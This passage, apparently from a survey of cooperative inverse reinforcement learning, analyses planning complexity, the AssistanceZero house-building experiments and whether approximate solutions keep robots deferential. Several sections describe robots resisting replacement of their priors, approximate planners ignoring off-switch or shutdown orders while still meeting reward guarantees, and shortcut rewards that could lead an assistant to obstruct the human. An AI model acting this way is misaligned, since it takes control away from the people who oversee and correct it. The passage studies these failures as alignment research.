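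He also thinks the biggest departure from rationality is that people act within layers of commitments. He kept answering questions instead of trading stocks on his phone because he had agreed to the interview, and he had agreed to it because he had written a book. A robot whose model left out these commitments would compare his answers with the wrong alternatives, much like the robot that assumed a shopper had seen the cheaper peanuts.

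Russell is less worried than Armstrong about perverse explanations of behavior, such as that a chess champion wants to lose but always chooses the opposite of what would achieve it. Russell would assume minimal rationality, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. If someone offered a lump of coal or $1,000 takes the money, the robot should infer that they prefer the money. Similarly, we could hardly say that a player who resigned whenever he could checkmate in one move wanted to win.

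This is the kind of normative assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong say a robot needs. Russell sees the disagreement as one of emphasis. The assumption is short, nearly everyone would accept it, and it rules out the explanation with two minus signs. A designer can therefore supply at least part of the human model without a complete theory of human values. The assumption is little help in interpreting choices that aren't obvious, such as Sedol's moves. For those, the robot has to rely on psychology.

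*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests that psychologists' formal models of how people infer one another's goals from actions and words could serve as a benchmark for reward functions that machines learn. A reward function that changed greatly under slightly different assumptions about cognition would deserve less trust. Agreement with the benchmark would show that the machine infers people's goals roughly as other people do, including where people get them wrong.

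Steadily improving the prior also requires designers to be able to replace the old one, and the debate over fully updated deference showed that a confident robot may resist this. Unless the designers have given the robot some doubt about its model of humans, or a separate reason to accept changes, progress in cognitive science will help only future robots.

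## How hard the optimal solution is to compute

The rules of a CIRL game determine which pair of policies is best, but a designer with a good prior and a good human model still has to compute that pair. This takes only a few lines of algebra in the office-supplies game, but the search in larger games can take longer than any computer could run.

### Planning with hidden information

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the simplest model of planning, one agent sees the complete state of the world before each action. Its policy therefore only has to list an action for each state at each time.

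In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only clues to the state. Suppose a robot is helping someone cook. It knows how people choose ingredients for each recipe, but not which recipe this person wants. The recipe is a hidden part of the state, and the person's choices are the clues. The policy has to give an action for every history of clues. If each step brings one of two clues, there are 2,046 histories over ten steps. With two actions available, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits. A planner doesn't have to list them all, because the agent's belief (its probability for each hidden state) contains everything in the history that matters for the next choice.

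In a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, several agents share a reward but have different observations. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that with only one agent, this is a POMDP. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) give the example of two robots that push a box together and lose time whenever they stop to communicate. Neither robot can choose its best push from a belief about the box alone, because the best push also depends on what the other robot will do, which depends on what that robot has seen. A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP in which the human has one private observation, θ, and the robot has none.

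### What the complexity results say

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work grows with the length of the problem's description. Three classes matter here, and each contains the one before it:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
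- NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a correct solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The planning problem is to decide whether any policy earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that this is P-complete for MDPs and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents. All three results assume that T is smaller than the number of states and that each probability and reward takes a fixed number of bits to write down.

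P and NEXP are known to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues think the worst cases most likely need doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, from about 4 billion at n = 5 to about 18 billion billion at n = 6. The known exact algorithms for POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case. A polynomial-time algorithm for POMDPs is very unlikely, but nobody has ruled one out.

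The proof for Dec-POMDPs shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with the puzzle of covering a square board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. In the corresponding game, each player secretly learns the position of one square and names a tile for it. The players lose a point if their answers break the rules of the puzzle. To be sure of never losing a point, they must agree beforehand on a tiling of the whole board. The game reveals the positions one bit at a time, so a game on a board of 1,024 by 1,024 squares takes only 40 steps, but the players need a plan for more than a million squares.

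These results cover a limited number of steps. Laidlaw and colleagues also cite a 2003 proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP with an infinite horizon, whether some policy reaches a given expected total. This holds with or without discounting, but discounting allows a good approximation. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, the steps after the first 200 add less than 0.001 to the total, so a planner can ignore them.

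### One coordinator instead of two players

CIRL games are easier than Dec-POMDPs in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in 2016 with a method that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis had developed for decentralised control. The method replaces the two players with a single imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that both players can see but does not see θ. At each step:

1. The coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a rule for the human. The rule lists one action for every possible θ.
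2. The human looks up the true θ in the rule and takes the action listed there.
3. The coordinator sees the action, works out which values of θ could have led to it, and updates the probabilities.

The threshold policy in the office game is a rule of this kind.

The coordinator faces a POMDP because it is a single agent with incomplete information. In an ordinary Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must include everything each player has privately seen, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. In a CIRL game, the only private information is θ, which never changes, so the hidden state is a world state paired with a reward parameter. There are |S|·|Θ| such pairs, or 1,000 with 100 world states and 10 reward parameters.

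It also follows that the robot's belief about θ is a sufficient statistic. For some optimal pair of policies, this belief is the only information from the past that the policies use. A robot that has watched someone cook for a month can therefore discard its records of individual meals once it has updated its belief on them.

The remaining difficulty is the number of choices the coordinator has. If the human has 5 actions and there are 10 reward parameters, the coordinator can choose among 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rules for the human at every step. If the robot also has 5 actions, there are 48,828,125 combinations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the larger set of actions may leave the problem very challenging.

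The reduction puts an upper limit on the difficulty of CIRL. It doesn't show that CIRL games are as hard as the hardest POMDPs, because in a CIRL game both players see the world state and the hidden parameter stays fixed. Results about POMDPs in general therefore don't automatically apply.

### Choosing the human's action separately for each reward

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. They start from value iteration, a standard method that plans backwards from the last step. Value iteration builds conditional plans for the robot, each consisting of an action now and a further plan for every action the human might take in response. It records the value of each plan σ in every combination of world state and reward parameter.

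Once the robot's plan is fixed, the planner knows how the robot would respond to each human action. The human knows both θ and the world state, so the planner can take one value of θ at a time and find the human's best action for it. The modified update is

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over a_H of Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · α_v(a_H)(s′, θ),

where α_σ(s, θ) is the value of plan σ, a_R is the robot's action under that plan, and v(a_H) is the plan that the robot follows after seeing a_H.

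The earlier calculation for the office game treated each value of θ separately. Given the robot's reply to each opening move, someone with θ = 0.49 does best to make one of each, whatever people with other values of θ would do. With 5 human actions and 10 possible reward parameters, the planner evaluates 50 combinations for each robot plan instead of all 9,765,625 rules that assign an action to each parameter. If the human were also unsure of something, their best action would depend on an average over situations they couldn't tell apart, so the planner couldn't treat each case separately.

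Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update still finds an optimal policy, and that it reduces the time and memory for each step of planning by a factor of |A_H| to the power |Θ|. They tested it on a cooking game. At each step, the human and the robot each prepare one ingredient or nothing, and both receive a reward of 1 if they complete the recipe the human wants. With two ingredients, exact planning took this many seconds:

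| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 |

Adding ingredients was much harder than adding recipes, because the number of robot plans still grows very fast. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, including doing nothing. There are 3 robot plans for the last step, 3 × 3³ = 81 for the last two steps, and 3 × 81³, or about 1.6 million, for the last three. With three ingredients, there are about 4.4 trillion plans for the last three steps. The real number is far lower because value iteration discards plans that aren't best under any belief. With three ingredients, the modified update finished in five seconds, while the standard one hadn't finished after two hours.

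For larger games, Malik and colleagues used the same idea in approximate methods, one of which calculates values only for a sample of beliefs. After an hour on a game with five ingredients, the standard version of this method had found a policy with a value of zero, while the modified version reached the maximum value with five, six and seven ingredients. One of the games they solved had about 10 billion states. However, the games had few possible reward functions, with at most six in the timing test.

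The update also works for imperfect humans. The planner averages over the human's possible actions, weighting each by how likely the human is to take it, instead of assuming the human takes the best one. The update works with any human model in which these probabilities depend only on the actions' long-run values, as they do in Boltzmann rationality.

In some solutions, the human teaches the robot in unusual ways. In a game where the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, the robot begins with meat, which both recipes need. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes. One who wants a sandwich does nothing. Preparing bread would be useful, but soup needs bread too, so the robot might misunderstand. The robot can infer from the waiting that the human wants a sandwich only if it expects people to teach this way, and people have to actually do so. In simulations with four recipes, the pair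 made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time when the human taught, about 70 per cent when a rational human acted as if alone, and about 40 per cent when that human also made random errors.

A pilot study with 12 people compared this robot with one that expected no teaching. The participants knew which robot was which. The robot that expected teaching did significantly better with five recipes, but no better with two, three or four.

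### A limit on fast algorithms

The modified update makes it easy to find the human's best response to a given robot. Finding the robot's best response to a given human is also easy when there is only one exchange, since the robot applies Bayes' rule and picks the reply with the highest expected reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves that finding the best pair of human and robot strategies is much harder in games with a single exchange, even when everyone knows the distribution of preferences.

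Suppose a person has one of six equally likely preferences, numbered 1 to 6, and can press one of two buttons. The robot assigns one of three dishes to each button and cooks the dish for the button pressed. Dish X satisfies preferences 1, 2, 3 and 4; dish Y satisfies 1, 2 and 5; dish Z satisfies 3, 4 and 6. The best assignment uses Y and Z, which together satisfy all six preferences. X satisfies the most preferences on its own, but pairing it with Y or Z satisfies only five.

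Improving the human's and robot's strategies one at a time may not find this solution. Suppose the robot makes dish X for the first button and dish Y for the second. People with preferences 1 to 4 press the first button, and those with the other two preferences press the second. Neither the human nor the robot can do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair stays at five out of six.

Anyone can check all the combinations of three dishes, but with 200 dishes and 20 buttons there are more than 10²⁷. The paper shows that games like this include the maximum coverage problem, in which someone must choose a fixed number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. Computer scientists already knew that this problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for a huge range of problems where decades of effort have failed to find one. A polynomial-time algorithm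 that guaranteed more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible reward would have the same consequence. This is a worst-case result, and many games are easier. If the person had six buttons, each preference could have its own, and this kind of structure makes the fast algorithm for action-separable games possible.

The paper also gives polynomial-time algorithms that reach the 63 per cent in repeated play. The human and the assistant learn separately over T rounds, and their total falls short of 63 per cent of the best fixed pair's total by an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the two agree on a code beforehand.

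This setting differs from a standard CIRL game in that the preference may change every round and the assistant sees the reward it has just earned, which a CIRL robot cannot use. The running time grows with the number of possible preferences, so the guarantee has no practical use for a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ of them. The paper leaves open the case of a long interaction with one fixed preference.

### AssistanceZero and the house-building game

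Laidlaw and colleagues give up guarantees to handle a much larger game. They fix a model of the human and look for an assistant that does well with it. They no longer have to choose both policies together, but the assistant still faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes the plan of the house.

The game takes place on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Each location contains air or one of nine kinds of block. A player can move, place a block or break one, which makes more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment. The human sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, but the assistant doesn't. A correct change to the building earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. The houses come from a dataset of structures people built in an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some aside for testing.

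They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy towards actions that led to higher rewards. PPO quickly learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't. The shared reward also depends on what the human does, so it was a noisy measure of how much the assistant's own actions helped. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking blocks usually lost points.

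Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the shared reward that defines the game with an easier training signal, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They also gave it extra training on choosing the right kind of block. These changes helped a little, and the best version built 7 per cent of the house. But they warn that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

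Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. The network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, known as heads:

- the assistant's promising actions;
- the total reward it can expect from here;
- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
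- the human's next action.

AlphaZero can simulate a game of chess because it is given the rules, including what counts as winning. AssistanceZero has to predict both the human's next action and the reward. In each simulation, the search picks an assistant action, samples a human action from the network's prediction, and works out the resulting state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted house plans. It repeats these steps until it reaches a state it hasn't visited, then uses the network to estimate the value from there and updates its value estimates for the earlier actions. Training then moves the network's suggested actions towards those the search selected most often.

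The method copes with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans by predicting each location separately instead of giving a probability to each plan. The network produces ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers. This loses some information. If a wall is equally likely to be all brick or all wood, the network can only give each block an even chance of being brick. But it makes new predictions after every action, so one brick can change its prediction for the whole wall. Nobody writes a prior in this system either, because the network learns what houses tend to look like from the training set.

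Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses they hadn't used in training. The simulated human here came from imitation of real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

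Turning off the search during the test made no difference, so the network had already learned to act well without it. But in a separate test, a network without memory built nothing useful, as one would expect when the clues to the goal are spread over the whole game.

No one knows the best possible score in this game, so the 27 per cent, though a large improvement on PPO, could be close to the optimum or far below it. There is no proof that AssistanceZero finds the best response even to its simulated human, and its search isn't designed to find the best pair of policies.

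### Which human to train with

An assistant that works well with a simulated human may be useless to a real one. To build their human models, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, half of them with an experienced player as the assistant. They compared eight models: two that maximise reward, three that imitate the recordings, and three that use piKL, a planner that combines the two approaches. The table compares four of them with real people, and a lower prediction error is better.

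| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The piKL model predicted almost as well and worked almost as fast as a person. The researchers then trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall and the reward-maximising models the worst. More computing power can improve the assistant's response to a human model, but it can't correct errors in the model itself.

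"AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games" takes the AssistanceZero assistant trained with piKL and compares it with one trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a network learns to copy expert behaviour. With a simulated human, the fine-tuned assistant built about 3 per cent of the house and AssistanceZero's built 26 per cent. The fine-tuned network had first learned from 10,000 simulated games without an assistant, but it had only nine games of expert help to copy. AssistanceZero trained on about 8 million steps of simulated play with a partner. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well fine-tuning would do with thousands of expert examples.

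In the final test, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned assistant, and with an expert human assistant, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

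This is good evidence that an approximate solution can help real people, even in a game with too many goals to list. But the houses in the study came from the same dataset as the training houses, so the assistant's implicit prior suited the task. The results don't show how well it would help someone build something quite unlike a house. Training also kept the human model fixed, whereas a real person may change how they build as they learn what the assistant understands.

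### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to language models, though they haven't tested this. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and each θ would be a written description of a task someone might want done. One language model would play the human, perhaps after extra training on real conversations. At the end of the conversation, another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

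Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly, typically one response at a time. An assistant trained over whole conversations would have a reason to ask questions early, because understanding the task better would increase its later reward. It would also gain less from fooling the simulated user, since the judge would know the real task. For a programming assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass, some of them hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

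A designer would still have to supply every part of a CIRL game. The collection of task descriptions acts as the prior, the model playing the user is the human model, and the judge determines what reward each description stands for. If the judge accepts poor work, more training will make the assistant better at producing that kind of work. The programming assistant has the same weakness wherever the tests don't capture what the user wants.

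## Whether intractability undermines CIRL as a model of alignment

Researchers use CIRL as a way of stating the alignment problem, as a design for robots that solve the game exactly, and as a standard for judging assistants built by other methods. The complexity results affect each use differently, mattering little for the first and a great deal for the second.

### A precise statement of a hard problem

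A problem can be well defined even if nobody can solve every case of it. Finding the shortest delivery route through a list of towns is a well-defined task, although no known method is fast for every list. Likewise, a CIRL game has an optimal pair of policies whether or not a computer can find it.

Christiano has suggested that some critics may have a different objection, that CIRL only restates the alignment problem in terms that suit AI researchers and so should be compared with other statements of the problem, not with proposed solutions. He wasn't sure that anyone held this view. One reply is that a precise restatement is useful because people can prove things about it. Carey's examples of faulty robots and Garber and colleagues' example of a file-deleting assistant are both objections to optimistic claims about deference. Both depend on having an exact game to analyse, but neither required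 solving a large one. For this use, false assumptions do more damage than slow computation. If people don't know their own reward function, for example, CIRL misdescribes the problem even in games that are easy to solve.

The difficulty may also be inherent in alignment itself. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models alignment as an exchange of messages that continues until people and AIs agree about the value of each objective. With one person, one AI and one objective, their estimates of its value must be within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. CIRL is a special case in which the objective is the shared reward and each message reports the sender's expected reward. CIRL also gives both players the same prior, which Nayebi considers unrealistic even for two people.

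That assumption saves a lot of communication. An earlier result by Aaronson shows that two perfectly rational agents with a common prior need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states the task has. Without a common prior, Nayebi's protocol needs on the order of

D + 1/(δ²ε²)

messages, where D is the number of states. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is more than 10³⁰.

For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's upper bound on running time grows exponentially with D. In one example, the bound is a number of steps about 26 billion digits long, even though the agents share a prior and the task has only one possible state. But if both agents can evaluate the objective in that state, they agree before sending any messages. The upper bound covers a very general protocol and doesn't show that every method is slow. Nayebi's lower bound is better evidence of a real barrier,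 because it shows that no protocol can stay efficient as the number of objectives or agents grows exponentially. He concludes that designers should be selective about how many objectives they try to align.

### An ideal that nobody can compute

CIRL can be defended as a standard by analogy with chess. Working backwards from every final position would show whether each earlier position is a win, a draw or a loss, but no computer can do this for the whole game. Programmers still rely on the definition of perfect play. A chess program searches some moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches, and programmers try to bring those estimates closer to the values the positions would have under perfect play.

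The optimal policy pair in a CIRL game can guide design in a similar way. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks raised the score, but Laidlaw and colleagues distrusted this shortcut because such training "no longer solves the assistance game".

Designers can also compare an assistant's performance with what the players would earn if the robot knew θ. No pair of policies can earn more than this, and the limit is easier to calculate than the optimum because the goal isn't hidden. In the office game, the robot that learned from the threshold policy came within about 1.1 of this limit, so even a perfect method could have added little. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the same kind of limit to prove that their block-building strategy is optimal. In most games, though, some of the gap is unavoidable because the robot has to act before it knows θ.

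The comparison with chess is weaker when it comes to feedback. Programmers can tell that a chess program plays badly because it loses games. A CIRL robot's reward depends on θ, which designers can observe only in experiments where they set the goal themselves, so the robot's mistakes about an ordinary owner's wishes may never appear in any score.

### What a nearly optimal robot may do

Theorems about deference describe robots that choose optimally. A guarantee for an approximate planner usually says only that its expected reward is within some amount ε of the best possible. Let Δ be the incentive to defer, the amount by which deferring beats the robot's best alternative. If a robot takes that alternative with probability q and otherwise defers, it loses qΔ on average. The guarantee therefore requires only that

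q ≤ ε/Δ.

If ε is at least as large as Δ, the robot can bypass the human every time and still satisfy the guarantee.

In the off-switch example, the robot that assigned harm a probability of 0.001 had an incentive to defer, Δ, of only 0.05. A planner with an error of up to 0.1 could let this robot bypass the human every time. The robot that assigned harm a probability of 0.1 had a Δ of 5, so the same planner could let it bypass the human at most 2 per cent of the time. The first robot's planner would need an error of no more than 0.001 to guarantee the same limit.

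Planning errors also make a bad prior more dangerous. With a rational human and an exact planner, the first robot deferred even though it might have underestimated the danger a hundredfold. With the approximate planner it may not, and if harm really has a probability of 0.1, bypassing the human loses 5 each time on average. That is fifty times the permitted error, because the planner measures its error by the robot's own prior. More generally, a policy that matches the optimum for everyone else can lose as much as

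ε / P(θ)

for people with parameter θ and still be within ε of optimal. With ε = 0.1 and P(θ) = 0.001, that loss is 100.

Rarely needed shutdown orders create a similar problem. Suppose ignoring a necessary order reduces reward by 50, but people have to give one in only 1 of 10,000 tasks. A robot that ignores every such order loses an average of 0.005 per task, which a test of total reward would probably miss.

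A guarantee of only a fraction of the optimum can be much weaker. The fast algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* approach at least 63 per cent of the best total, with rewards between 0 and 1. Adding 50 to each off-switch payoff and dividing the result by 60 puts the payoffs on that scale. The robot with the strong incentive then values deferring at 0.983 and acting at 0.9, so it could bypass the human every time and still earn more than 91 per cent of the optimum.

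These calculations show that an approximate robot could ignore the switch even with a good reward guarantee, so designers have to establish deference separately. Sometimes they can do so without solving the game. If the human is rational, knows the value u of the action and loses nothing by being asked, deferring is at least as good as acting for every possible u. A designer could program the robot to defer whenever those conditions hold, though someone would still have to recognise when they do. Designers can also test for obedience. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a robot disobeys fewer than 1 per cent of orders, they would need to see it obey about 300 orders without a failure, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the test.

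Some common approximations remove the incentive to defer. One saves computation by planning with the mean of the uncertain reward and revising that mean when new evidence arrives. If harm has a probability of 0.1, a robot that plans this way treats the proposed action as worth exactly 4. It expects a rational human to allow the action, so it values both acting and deferring at 4, whereas the full calculation gave deferring a value of 9.

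Another approximation, QMDP, assumes that the robot will know everything after one more step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac adapt it to two players and prove that it is exact in games where a single human move can reveal the goal, but they describe it as optimistic in general. In the attic, a robot that planned this way would expect to know tomorrow whether the owner wants the letters, so it would never have a reason to ask if waiting carried no penalty.

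### A person who does no planning

An optimal solution to CIRL is a pair of policies, and the human has to follow one of them. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee and can press one of two unlabelled buttons, one red and one blue. In one optimal pair, red means tea and blue means coffee, and in another the colours are reversed. If the person follows the first pair and the robot follows the second, the person always gets the wrong drink, even though each is following half of an optimal pair. A faster computer wouldn't help, because both pairs are equally good and the person and the robot have to choose the same one.

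In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguished calculating an optimal pair of policies from solving a CIRL game in practice, which also requires each player to cope with uncertainty about what the other will do. They conceded that programming both players to follow an agreed policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", but suggested that calculating one might help in training people to be better teachers. They left the coordination problem to later work.

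*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* addresses that problem for repeated games, but gives the human most of the planning. In each round, the human's algorithm uses all earlier preferences to calculate a policy for both players, then follows the human's part. The assistant doesn't see this plan, so it keeps a separate record for each human action and learns which replies earn the most reward. It has to learn new replies whenever the plan changes, so the human's algorithm is designed to change the plan rarely. If the two have agreed on a code, the human can instead encode the assistant's new policy in a series of actions. The proof needs a stable human and an adaptive assistant, which seems a sensible division of labour, but no ordinary user would run the human's algorithm.

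If the person follows a fixed habit, the same assistant can still learn the best reply to it. Over T rounds, the assistant's average shortfall from that reply shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. The result may still be worse than the best pair could achieve, as in the example with six preferences and two buttons.

A CIRL robot can't learn from its rewards in this way, but it can treat the person's behaviour as fixed and plan its best response to a model of it. This removes the coordination problem and leaves an ordinary POMDP. The robot still tries to earn reward for the person, learns from what they do, and asks questions when the answers are useful enough to justify asking. However, it is no longer guaranteed to be part of the best possible team, and its plan is only as good as its model of the person. The loss can be small, as in the office game, where it averaged less than 0.3 in the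 robot's round. The robot can do much worse by following its half of an optimal pair of policies with someone who doesn't know the other half, as simulations of Malik and colleagues' cooking game showed.

Work on bounded rationality replaces the perfect human with one who chooses imperfectly. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot proposes a new risotto recipe to someone whose "type" includes their taste and how reliably they choose. If the robot defers, the person judges the recipe by a noisy sense of its value, so they don't have to solve the game. But the model assumes that the parameters describing the person are common knowledge, so the robot has to know in advance what kind of mistakes to expect.

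Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pragmatic robot by arguing that it gives people more control, regardless of how accurately it models them. In their block-building task, a person can get either shape from the pragmatic robot without working through its reasoning about their reasoning. They only have to discover what each move does, as people do with unfamiliar light switches. Both players can also derive the convention from how someone would build alone, so it isn't arbitrary. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare it to a focal point, such as meeting at noon when nobody has named a time.

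This is a good answer for tasks that people repeat and can watch. It helps less if the person has only one attempt, or if there are many more goals than moves.

### A wider hypothesis space is harder to plan with

To avoid leaving out the true reward, designers should include every feature that might matter. If each feature has ten possible weights, five features give 100,000 reward functions and ten give 10 billion. Each additional feature makes Θ ten times larger, so a planner that handles every θ separately has to do at least ten times as much work.

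Learning is much less sensitive to the size of Θ than planning is, because the number of observations needed can grow as slowly as its logarithm. A robot could therefore learn the right θ from a reasonable amount of evidence and still be unable to plan with all the possibilities it started with.

A wider Θ also requires more accurate planning. If the designer spreads the prior evenly over 1,000 times as many reward functions, each gets a thousandth of its former probability. By the ε/P(θ) calculation, the planner's error must then be 1,000 times smaller to give each person the same protection. A narrower Θ makes an accurate plan easier to compute but increases the risk that the plan pursues the wrong goal.

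The trade-off is less severe when Θ has a useful structure. With Malik and colleagues' update, extra hypotheses add fairly little computation if the designer can list them. When rewards are weighted sums of features and the robot has nothing more to learn, it needs only the mean of each weight, which is ten numbers for ten features. In Nayebi's example, a belief is made up of independent yes-or-no facts, so a computer can fix the facts it has learned and sample the others one at a time, without going through every combination. He doubts that real problems are ever this simple.

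People's preferences may also not be independent. Suppose a couple wants either an early dinner and a quiet evening or a late dinner and a party, with equal probability. A robot that treats the dinner and evening preferences as independent gives a total probability of one half to combinations the couple never wants, such as an early dinner followed by a party. Assuming independence makes planning easier, but in this case it gives the robot a wrong prior.

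### What learned approximations change

Published judgements about tractability differ partly because they concern different tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that assistance games are tractable in complex environments, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that planning over the robot's beliefs is still too slow to do in real time. AssistanceZero does much of its computation during training and computes only an approximate solution. The building game also has no off switch, so its scores don't show whether an approximate assistant would defer.

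AssistanceZero loosens the trade-off between a wide Θ and tractable planning by predicting each location separately. But the implicit prior it learns from the training houses can change in ways that no designer intended. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal predictions tended to overfit to the most recently seen houses, so they added a penalty for moving too far from the network's earlier predictions. The order of the training houses would not have affected a written prior.

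The network also replaces Bayes' rule with a learned estimate of the posterior, which removes the guarantee that enough good evidence will correct a low prior probability. It may give every block type some probability and still fail to respond properly when someone builds something unlike the training houses. A plan can therefore be almost impossible for the robot to learn even if the network gives it some probability.

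Nayebi suggests that AIs trained largely on human-generated data might have priors close to people's on average. This could make agreement easier to reach, but the priors could still be far off about unusual preferences. A designer can look up the probability of a particular θ in an explicit prior. With a network, the designer still has to think of unusual goals to test, and then has to simulate people who have them and check whether the network's predictions change as those people act.
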